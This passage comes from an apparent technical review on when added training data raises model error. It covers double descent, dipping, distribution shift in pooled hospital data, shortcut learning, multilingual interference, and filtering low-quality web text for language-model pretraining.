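For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. In the 2020 paper, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer classified pictures of clothing. Its error peaked as data grew when it had too little regularisation, but not when regularisation was tuned. The same paper reports that tuned weight decay largely removed the peak in five-layer networks on CIFAR-100, but that experiment varied network size and kept the data fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about adding data to a deep network. The theory for neural networks is still incomplete. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the peak as rigorously characterised in linear regression and related models, but calls the situation in nonlinear deep networks "more complex".

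Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, found that as they weakened weight decay, the test error of several image networks fell, rose and fell again. Tuning over a narrow range of strengths could therefore settle on the worse of two minima. In a two-layer network, they found that penalising the second layer more heavily than the first removed the second minimum and reduced the lowest test error.

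### Why scaling studies show no peak

The smooth power laws in the previous section are evidence that the peak is uncommon in large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, suggest that this is because of regularisation, which can be an explicit penalty, early stopping or a side effect of the training algorithm. They argue that double descent is an edge case with little bearing on practice, and that research on it is useful mainly for testing broader theories. They discuss peaks that appear as models grow, but the same reasoning applies to peaks that appear as data grows.

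This explanation fits the steady gains that Kim and colleagues got from larger models after tuning weight decay. They point out that the theory of regularised regression predicts such gains. However, their experiment too varied model size, not the amount of data.

But regularisation may not be the only reason. A language model trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter does not come close to predicting every training token correctly. Under the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, such a model has far more data than it can fit, so more data should help. Repeated passes over a small dataset bring a model closer to the threshold.

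Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains why models with many more parameters than they need perform well. Such a model can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to find a simple one. Wilson measures this simplicity with effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. As a model grows, this number rises until the model can fit all its data, then falls along with the test error. The same happens in linear models, so Wilson doesn't consider it peculiar to neural networks.

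A peak could still occur in ordinary use. Training a network just large enough to fit a few thousand unreliably labelled examples, for a long time and without regularisation, would meet all the known conditions. Peaks may also have other causes. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that linear models with noiseless labels can have several peaks when the training data come from sources with different statistical structure.

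### Dipping: a rise that never recovers

With a peak, enough further data always undoes the increase in error. In dipping, the error may fall at first, but it then rises and stays above its earlier minimum, even with unlimited data. According to Loog and Viering, dipping can occur only if the model cannot express the best possible rule and training minimises something other than the measure used in testing.

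For example, suppose there is one input, x, and two equally common classes. All of class A is at x = 0, while 90% of class B is at x = 1 and 10% is at x = −20. The model fits a straight line by least squares to labels of −1 for A and +1 for B, then predicts B wherever the line is above zero, so it can split the inputs at only one point. The best split predicts B when x is above ½ and misclassifies only the members of B at −20, which are 5% of all cases.

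With one training example from each class, the example from B is usually at x = 1. The line then crosses zero at ½, which gives the best division. One time in ten, the example from B is at −20 and the error is 45%. The average error over both cases is 9%. As the training set grows, it becomes more likely to contain a substantial share of points at −20, which strongly affect a least-squares line because they are so far away. Once they make up more than 1 in 21 of the examples from B, the line's slope reverses and the model assigns everything at x = 1 to class A.

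| Training examples per class | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 44% |
| Unlimited | 45% |

Unlimited data lowers the squared error, which is what training minimises, even though it raises the error rate. The line through x = 0 and x = 1 has an average squared error of about 88 on new data, almost all of it from the points at −20, whereas the line from unlimited data has 0.98. Unlimited data would not produce this result if the model could divide the inputs twice, or if training directly minimised the number of mistakes.

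Loog and Viering cite a much worse case, a 2012 construction by Ben-David and colleagues in which linear classifiers trained on any of a broad family of standard losses approach an error rate of nearly 100% as data grows. The second condition holds in most practical work, since networks are usually trained on a smooth loss but tested on accuracy. The first condition is harder to meet with a large network, which can express very complicated rules. But Yan and colleagues found dipping on real tabular data too, with error that rose and did not recover within the range they measured.

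More data can increase the expected loss even when training minimises exactly the loss used in testing. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019), Loog, Viering and Mey constructed problems where this happens before the loss recovers. They could place the rise at any training-set size, so it does not depend on an interpolation threshold. Their experiments also showed that regularisation can make these rises worse.

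### Learners that keep the old model

A simple safeguard is to keep the old model until a new one proves better. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, turned this into an algorithm for data that arrives in batches. The algorithm sets aside part of each new batch, trains a new model on the rest together with all earlier data, and compares the new model with the best old one on the part set aside. It switches only if a statistical test finds the new model significantly better. It then adds the set-aside examples to the training data for later models.

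If the test wrongly approves a model with probability at most α, then the probability that the error never rises over n rounds is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. This lower bound is weak over many rounds, falling to only 13% for α = 0.05 and 40 rounds. Raising it to 95% over 40 rounds would require an α of about 0.0013, and a test that strict would also reject many real improvements.

The algorithm did much better in practice than its guarantee. Viering and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with tuned regularisation on MNIST and two artificial problems, one that produces a peak and one that produces dipping. All three methods used a linear classifier. The table gives the error rate averaged over the whole learning curve and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the error rose.

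| Method | Peaking problem | Dipping problem | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.8% (31%) | 49% (50%) | 42% (27%) |
| Keep the old model unless the new one is significantly better | 20.8% (under 1%) | 38% (under 1%) | 41% (under 1%) |
| Tuned regularisation | 14.7% (43%) | 49% (50%) | 35% (45%) |

Tuned regularisation gave the lowest error on the peaking problem and MNIST, where it removed every rise from the average learning curve. It did not help with dipping. Even where it worked, the error in individual runs rose in more than 40% of rounds, because a new batch can be unrepresentative by chance. Those rises may matter more than the average curve to someone who will train on only one sequence of batches.

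The safeguard sometimes reduces accuracy. Examples set aside for the comparison cannot help train the current model, and when there are few of them, the test may not detect a modest improvement. The algorithm can then keep an old model indefinitely. Larger comparison sets prevent this but leave less data for training in each round. A looser rule that switches whenever the new model scores at least as well also prevents it, but on MNIST the error rose in 12% of rounds under that rule.

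A guarantee against getting worse also does little to ensure quality, since a program that ignores its data and always returns the same model satisfies it. Later work sought guarantees that still allow learning. Loog and Viering report that Mhammedi (2021) found a way to avoid setting data aside, under an assumption that limits the model's complexity. They also report that Bousquet and colleagues (2022) proved that wherever a classification task can be learned reliably from a finite sample, some learner does so without its expected error ever rising as data is added. Loog and Viering list the corresponding question for predicting numbers as open.

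## When does data from a different source hurt?

Larger datasets are often more mixed, because the extra examples come from another hospital, website or country. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. Data from a different source reduces the error that comes from having few examples, but adds error because the sources differ. Estimating an average is a simple example of this tradeoff.

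### A little helps, a lot hurts

Suppose a hospital wants to know the average level of some substance in its patients' blood. It pools measurements from n of its own patients with m measurements from a second hospital, where the true average differs by b. Within each hospital, measurements vary with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the pooled average is

s²/(n + m) + (m·b/(n + m))².

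The first term is random error, which shrinks with each added measurement. The second is bias, which grows as more of the pooled data comes from the other source. The middle column below shows the formula's values for n = 100, s = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Foreign measurements (m) | Error, all weighted equally | Error, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0093 |
| 100 | 0.0150 | 0.0083 |
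| 1,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0080 |
| Unlimited | 0.0400 | 0.0080 |

The error is lowest at about 14 foreign measurements, and with 34 or more the hospital would do better to use only its own. In general, pooling beats local data alone as long as the foreign share is below s²/(n·b²). That limit is 25% with 100 local patients and 2.5% with 1,000, so data from the same second hospital can help a small clinic but hurt a large one. With fewer than 25 local patients, pooling beats local data alone no matter how much foreign data is added. Pooling health records from several institutions showed a similar pattern in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), with only modest gains over a full local dataset and the most benefit where local data were scarce.

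The last column assumes that the hospital knows which measurements are foreign and gives them less weight. Adding foreign data then never raises the error, but even an unlimited amount lowers it only as much as 25 extra local measurements would (s²/b²). Choosing the best weight requires some idea of b. Low-quality web text and machine-generated text can be biased in the same way.

### The same pattern in neural networks

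De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that adding data from a different source can first lower an image network's error and then raise it. In one experiment, networks learned to tell upright birds from upright cats, and the foreign data were rotated pictures of birds and cats. Adding slightly rotated pictures lowered the error steadily. With larger rotations, the error fell at first and then rose as more pictures were added. Heavily blurred pictures had a similar effect on a task with frogs and horses, as did sketches added to a small set of photographs.

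Some foreign data only helped. As the researchers added ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10, the error on CIFAR-10 kept falling, though more slowly than with extra CIFAR-10 pictures. With more target examples, the initial benefit of foreign data shrank or vanished, and in some cases the error rose from the start, consistent with the formula for large n. A well-known theoretical bound from 2010 has a similar trade-off between chance error and bias, but De Silva and colleagues found it far too loose to predict the pattern.

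They then tried to prevent the rise in error without identifying the foreign examples to the network. Data augmentation and pretraining lowered the error overall, but it still rose as foreign examples were added. Tuning the training settings on a validation set of only target examples did not prevent the rise either.

When they did use the identity of the foreign examples, they could train on a weighted loss,

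α·(average loss on target examples) + (1 − α)·(average loss on foreign examples).

With the best α for each dataset, the error no longer rose. The best α was often close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different images helped slightly. Setting α to one half worked for the sketches but not for pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks. So besides knowing which examples are foreign, one sometimes needs held-out target data to choose α.

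De Silva and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept because real datasets often don't mark which examples came from a different source. But medical data usually records the hospital. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) describes a method that uses this information together with a small sample from the target hospital. In simulations, the method beat plain pooling when hospitals differed moderately or strongly, but it had no advantage without the target sample.

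### Choosing which hospitals to add

If some sources are closer to the target than others, it would help to identify them before training. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tried this with intensive care records from 12 US hospitals, using 1,500 training patients from each to predict deaths. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, which is 0.5 for guessing.

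Adding one hospital's records raised a linear model's AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. To measure the distance between two hospitals, the researchers trained a classifier to tell their records apart, and treated more confident classification as greater distance. At one hospital, local data alone gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

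The distance is only a rough guide to how well a model trained at one hospital will work at another, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with performance. The effect of adding data also depends on the model. At another hospital, even data from the three most distant hospitals slightly improved a recurrent neural network.

### When the source becomes a shortcut

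Pooling data can also hurt when the test set includes both sources. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital, with nine labels such as pneumonia. They compared networks trained on data from one hospital with networks trained on data from two, and tested them on data from both. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and called the lowest of the four figures the worst-group accuracy.

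Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers cut the pooled dataset to the size of the original, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings. The larger amount of data had evidently been offsetting some of the harm.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not reflect the disease itself. About 40% of the images in CheXpert, a collection from one hospital, show pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), but only 6% of those in PadChest, from another hospital, do. Suppose a certain shadow is three times as common in patients with effusion as in those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow then has a 67% chance of effusion at the first hospital and 16% at the second. A network that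 recognises the hospital can reduce its average error by diagnosing effusion from the shadow at the first hospital but not at the second, but it will then miss some patients at the second hospital who have effusion.

This explains how pooling can raise average accuracy, as Zech and colleagues found in 2018, and still lower worst-group accuracy. For this to happen, the network must also recognise the hospital, which is easy. A network could tell two of the hospitals from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists more visible clues, including text markers and letters showing left and right.

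The pattern of errors supports the explanation. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, accuracy rose for the groups that the shortcut would label correctly and fell for the others. The harm also tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added hospital. This is weaker evidence, because adding many healthy patients can make a network less likely to predict disease at either hospital, even if it doesn't use the image's source.

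### Why balancing helps only sometimes

The obvious remedy is to equalise the disease rates across hospitals, so that the hospital alone no longer predicts disease. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the hospital where the disease was rarer. Of the 47 settings where pooling did harm, balancing improved worst-group accuracy over pooling in 45, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33. Of the 61 settings where pooling did no harm, balancing made the result worse in 26.

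Balancing can lower accuracy partly because it throws data away. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in one collection, MIMIC, and 1.3% in another, NIH. Matching the rates means discarding about four-fifths of the NIH images. When the researchers held dataset size fixed, accuracy fell in 16% of settings instead of 27%.

Equal disease rates also don't remove every link between hospital and disease. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes images brighter, and the disease does too. A moderately bright image could show a healthy patient from that hospital or a sick one from the other. The best guess depends on how many images come from each hospital, even if their disease rates match. This problem arises when the hospital can't be identified with certainty from the image. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the condition for which the hospital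 was hardest to identify from the trained networks' internal activations.

Adding outside data also hurt a mammogram classifier. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier on exams from a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious cases are rare, and then added abnormal cases from two outside collections. The AUC on the Canadian test set fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. The same network could also identify which collection an exam came from almost perfectly, even though all the exams were preprocessed the same way.

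This was an extreme form of pooling. Every outside image was abnormal, so during training the network could classify those images correctly just by recognizing their source. Each training batch also contained a fixed number of abnormal cases, so the outside cases displaced Canadian ones. The result supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about how often ordinary pooling does harm.

Training on more hospitals doesn't necessarily prepare a network for a new one either. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained networks on one or two collections of retinal photographs and tested them on another. The average AUC was 0.702 with one source and 0.695 with two, compared with 0.913 when single-source networks were tested on their own collection. The second source brought no benefit, though the difference is too small to count as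 harm.

### Rare classes in a growing dataset

A network can become less accurate on a class with a fixed number of examples as the rest of the dataset grows, even when all the new examples are correct. In *When More Data Hurts*, Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022) studied this in the kind of system voice assistants use to sort requests into intents, such as playing the radio or asking about traffic. They kept one intent at 30 examples and enlarged the training set from 750 to 18,000 examples. Overall accuracy rose, while accuracy on the fixed intent generally fell.

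One cause could be class imbalance, since the intent's share of the training data drops from 4% to 0.17% while its share of the test data stays the same. The researchers tried copying the 30 examples to restore the original share, and tried a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing intent. Both often raised accuracy on the rare intent, but neither reliably stopped the decline.

They found a second cause, which they call source signal dilution. In the full dataset, about 78% of requests for the radio contain "radio", "fm" or "play". These words identify radio requests almost perfectly in a small training set, but a larger set contains many other requests that use them. For example, suppose that a training set has 30 radio requests whatever its size, that all 30 contain one of the words, and that 1% of other requests do too. Of the requests with such a word, about 81% are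 for the radio in a set of 750 examples, but only about 14% are in a set of 18,000.

To test this, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the competing requests with others that lacked the words, keeping the class proportions the same. The decline often shrank, and accuracy on several intents rose instead. This is good evidence that dilution contributes to the harm. However, removing the competing requests made the network worse at requests that contain "play" but mean something else, and developers who used this fix would have to discard more data with every new intent.

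The effect was less regular on a harder task, translating a request into a short program. With 100 training examples of a new function and up to about 120,000 examples in total, accuracy on that function rose at some training set sizes and fell at others. The system probably also learned to write valid programs from the extra data, which would have offset some of the dilution.

### Languages and tasks that share one model

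The pooled average in the first example was wrong because one number had to describe two hospitals. A language model can detect whether a text is in English or Turkish and respond accordingly, so it doesn't face quite the same problem. But it has to store what it has learned about both languages in the same parameters. If two languages, or two tasks, need different values of the same parameter, training produces a compromise that suits neither. A larger model has more parameters, so it can represent them more separately.

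According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually hurts those with plenty of data, while languages with little data can benefit from similar ones. Researchers call the loss of performance the curse of multilinguality. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) observed both effects in a very small model (1.49 million parameters) that rewrites online spellings such as "tmrw" in standard form. Across ten language datasets, the average score was 0.312 when the model trained on one alone, 0.316 with two and 0.191 with twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 alone to 0.088. Spanish and Italian, which had the fewest misspellings to learn from, did better with more languages, although the model still introduced more errors than it fixed.

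Rahbar limited all runs to the same number of training steps, so each language also received less training as the number of languages grew. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping the data and compute for each language fixed. Its models read text as images. At 86 million parameters, going from 4 to 16 languages lowered scores for the original four languages on all five benchmarks. A model with 307 million parameters and 16 languages beat the small four-language model on all five. Greater size therefore made up for the loss, but the researchers did not train a large model on only four languages, so the added languages may still lower a large model's scores.

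Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how the penalty depends on size, drawing on experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They extended the three-term loss formula to a model trained equally on K languages:

L = E + A·K^0.11/N^a + B·K^(−0.04)/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of tokens per language. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the model term by about 16%, because the languages compete for parameters. It lowers the data term by about 5%, because they also learn from one another. According to the formula, a model-limited network therefore gets worse with more languages, but a data-limited one can improve. The change from one language to four lowers the loss if the model term is less than about a third of the data term.

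According to the formula, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens to serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them. That is 32% fewer tokens for each language and about 3.8 times the compute. These figures are averages, and the choice of languages matters. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but even languages that share a script interfered with each other on average. Their mean score was −0.23, where zero means no effect, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts.

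In larger models, the penalty can be too small to notice. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. This is a mild test, because the added languages are rare and so made up little of the data. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, which they attribute to the lower quality of the text in rare languages.

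The same study shows that the effect of having less data in a language can easily be mistaken for interference from another. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the English share to half or more left less data for the other languages, and their loss increased. When the other languages were kept at 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, their loss hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the total. Foroutan and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Chuang and colleagues in which the curse disappeared in larger models that match images with text.

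Some models still show the curse of multilinguality. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026), multilingual models were consistently worse than monolingual ones at distinguishing the senses of English and Spanish words. Several signs of limited capacity, including splitting more words into multiple tokens, statistically accounted for the gap, but this is a correlation among existing models. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages well grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. The proof concerns what a model could represent, and the paper still found the curse in trained models, where its size depended on the data, compute and evaluation method.

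## Should low-quality data be filtered out or kept?

A model needs capacity to learn low-quality text, as it does to learn an extra language. Much of the web looks like poor training material, such as spam, navigation menus and paragraphs copied from page to page, and language model developers usually discard most of it before pretraining. Filtering clearly improves a model when compute only allows training on a small part of the available text. With much more compute, a sufficiently large model can do better without filtering.

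### How developers filter web text

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens of text from its pre-2023 pages. Their pipeline removes documents in stages, starting with simple rules and ending with a learned quality score. Mohri and colleagues ran parts of this pipeline on a random sample of 670 million tokens. They applied each of the first three filters below on its own, while the last two combine many steps.

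| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a small classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these rules and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
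| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents with a high quality score, after removal of duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

To build a quality score, a developer trains a small classifier to tell a reference set of good documents from ordinary web text. If it trains on equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier gives a document x the score

s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x)),

where g(x) is the probability of x in the reference set and w(x) its probability in ordinary web text. The developer scores every document and keeps the top few per cent.

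The choice of reference set matters a lot. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining chatbot-style questions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 across 22 tasks with this reference set and 35.7 with Wikipedia, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They also found that human ratings of document quality did little to help choose a filter.

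The score is an imperfect measure of similarity to good text because it depends on the ratio of g to w, so a document can score highly just by being unlike the rest of the web. In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but with most reference sets the strictest selections made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. One classifier also favoured short documents because its reference documents were short. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing the worst text.

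### Why filtering wins on a limited budget

In one of the standard settings that Li and colleagues devised for comparing datasets, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trains on 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion. The model uses less than 2% of the pool with or without filtering, so a filter changes which tokens it trains on without reducing their number.

Strict filtering worked best under these conditions. Keeping the top 10% of documents by quality score gave the 41.0 mentioned above, while keeping the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 20% gave 38.7. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their filtered text, code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, which in 2024 was the best result for a model trained on public data. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train, scored 66%.

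Even adding respected sources could hurt performance once the web text was well filtered. In tests with a smaller model, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers. This raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three web datasets with less careful filtering, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the better-filtered DCLM-Baseline.

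In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much compute filtering saves. A model trained on text that the DCLM quality filter had selected from RefinedWeb needed on average 2.6 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as one trained on RefinedWeb itself. The saving was about tenfold on easy science questions, but zero on a test of everyday physical reasoning. This is probably because knowledge of science is concentrated in certain documents that a filter can pick out, whereas everyday reasoning is spread across ordinary text.

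Later work continues to find benefits from filtering at fixed budgets. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same web data. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes how to combine several labels, such as educational level and how soon the content will go out of date, to recover useful documents that a single quality score ranks low.

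Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of datasets hardly changed between small and large models, which suggests that researchers can find the best filter by experimenting on small models. But in each of the settings they compared, the pool was about 57 times the training budget, so their experiments could not show what happens when there is enough compute to use up the filtered text.

### When there is enough compute for the whole pool

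The 670-million-token sample is small enough for a model to train on many times. Mohri and colleagues trained models on the whole sample and on each of the five filtered versions. They varied the model size and the length of training, and tuned the weight decay. Across all their experiments, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They averaged the test loss over three collections of fairly clean text: filtered English web pages, educational web pages and machine-written articles.

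With long enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point sooner. With 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, and loss was still falling as model size increased.

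The smallest models behaved differently. Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool. The loss on unfiltered text was still falling slowly, but it did not appear likely to ever drop below the loss on any of the four more loosely filtered versions.

Surprisingly, training on unfiltered text gave better predictions of English text in these tests, even though nearly three-quarters of the pool had failed the English filter. Results on three question-answering benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

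DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters. To test whether the filtered datasets were simply too small, Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. The extra text gave filtering an advantage it would not have in practice, because filtering the whole web equally strictly would also keep only about 2% of it.

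A more serious concern is that Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5, far below the 3.2 that worked best for Kim and colleagues' largest model. Small datasets are the easiest to overfit, so the filtered versions would probably have gained most from testing a wider range of values. The unfiltered pool might still have given better results, but perhaps by a smaller margin or only after longer training.

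### Adding junk on purpose

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered pool. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together in random order. For the second, they took additional web documents and shuffled the words in them. In the most extreme case, the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original pool, so only about 11% of the training data was intact.

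The smallest models did worse with either kind of junk, in any amount, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled text overtook those trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model with the eightfold addition, which was still behind at 100 billion tokens, although its loss was still falling.

Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words appear together. If "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related. Random strings contain no such information, and they mostly just affected larger models less. A small amount, equal to 20% of the pool, did seem to improve results slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that it may have acted as regularisation, or that strings of short words separated by spaces resemble real text enough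 to be somewhat useful.

A model can ignore junk only if it can detect it. A few words into a shuffled document, the model can detect that the order is wrong and adjust its predictions, but the first word gives no sign of shuffling. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on only the first token of each document, the advantage of adding shuffled text disappeared, and they do not expect a larger model to recover it.

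### Why a large model can tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that, as with languages, a large model can handle good and bad text with separate components while a small one cannot. They illustrate this with a linear model that passes each input x through r hidden units:

prediction = U·Vᵀ·x.

The matrix V combines the inputs into r numbers, and U turns those numbers into an output. The number r is called the rank, and it plays the part of model size. The data come from several tasks, each with its own kind of input, so it is always possible to tell them apart. With unlimited data, the lowest expected squared error that a model of rank r can reach is

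noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

The σ's, in descending order, are the singular values of the correct input-output rule, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs. Each measures the importance of one independent pattern. A model of rank r learns only the r most important patterns.

For example, suppose 90% of the data is junk and 10% is useful. Junk inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and useful inputs are (0, 1) or (0, −1). The correct output is always a copy of the input, with no noise. Then σ₁² = 0.9 and σ₂² = 0.1.

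With one hidden unit, all of the model's outputs lie on a single line. If the line points in the junk direction, the model copies junk inputs perfectly and gives zero for every useful one. Tilting the line towards the useful direction raises the squared error on junk from 0 to some amount t and lowers the error on useful inputs from 1 to 1 − t. The average error is then

0.9·t + 0.1·(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8·t,

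which is lowest at t = 0. The best rank-1 model therefore learns only the junk.

| Model | Error on junk | Error on useful inputs | Average on the mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 1, trained on everything | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rank 1, trained on useful data only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rank 2, trained on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering out junk lets the rank-1 model learn the useful task and makes no difference to the rank-2 model. Even an imperfect filter can be enough. If it removes nine-tenths of the junk, 9 junk examples remain for every 10 useful ones, and the best rank-1 model then learns the useful task instead of the junk. Junk does no harm when it requires the same output pattern as the useful data, because one hidden unit can then handle both.

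This model explains why junk might be harmless to a large network, but not why shuffled text improved one. It also assumes unlimited data and describes only the best possible solution, so it leaves out how long a network takes to find that solution when useful examples are rare.

### Junk that slows learning

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies that gave facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer. They then measured how many bits of this knowledge the models stored. A model could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

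They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk, biographies of 100 million other people. They still showed the model each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long, but the model stored 20 times less useful information. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of about 100 million. More exposures reduced this drop, but even with 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored 1.3 times less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk, despite training for 80 times as long.

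Allen-Zhu and Li describe the junk's effect as slower learning of the useful facts. The junk did not fill up the model, because in the runs with 100 exposures each junk person appeared less than once on average, too rarely for the model to learn much about them. Limited capacity therefore only partly explains why junk does harm.

Two variations support the idea that the harm depends on the kind of junk. When the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, it didn't affect how well the model learned the useful facts, presumably because the model soon learned the junk. And when Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the marker and 300 exposures, the model did as well as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers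 could get a similar benefit by putting the website's name at the start of each document, which would be an alternative to discarding the less useful sites.

These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. In both, longer training reduced the damage, and junk did less harm when a model could recognise it. The biographies are a harder case than random strings, because without a marker the useless ones look exactly like the useful ones. Real web text probably falls between the two in difficulty.

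### Does the best filter loosen as compute grows?

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that the best filter becomes gradually looser as compute increases in models that learn to match images with captions. They started from 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose image and caption match best. When models trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, those using the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks than those using the unfiltered set. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered set did better.

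Their fitted curves for a similar filter suggest keeping the top 10% of the data for up to 100 million pairs seen in training, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They attribute the change to repeated examples gradually losing their value. After 450 million pairs, a model trained on the filtered set has gone through it about 35 times, while one trained on the full set has gone through it only 3.5 times. The change may come later for larger pools, because this kind of training compares each pair with many others and a larger pool offers far more comparisons.

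Mizrahi and colleagues found the same trend in language models without any repetition. They ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. They did this for two pools: DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, which includes machine-rephrased text. For each level of compute C, they considered the model size that made best use of it. The best percentage to keep was then approximately

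4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25 for Nemotron-CC,

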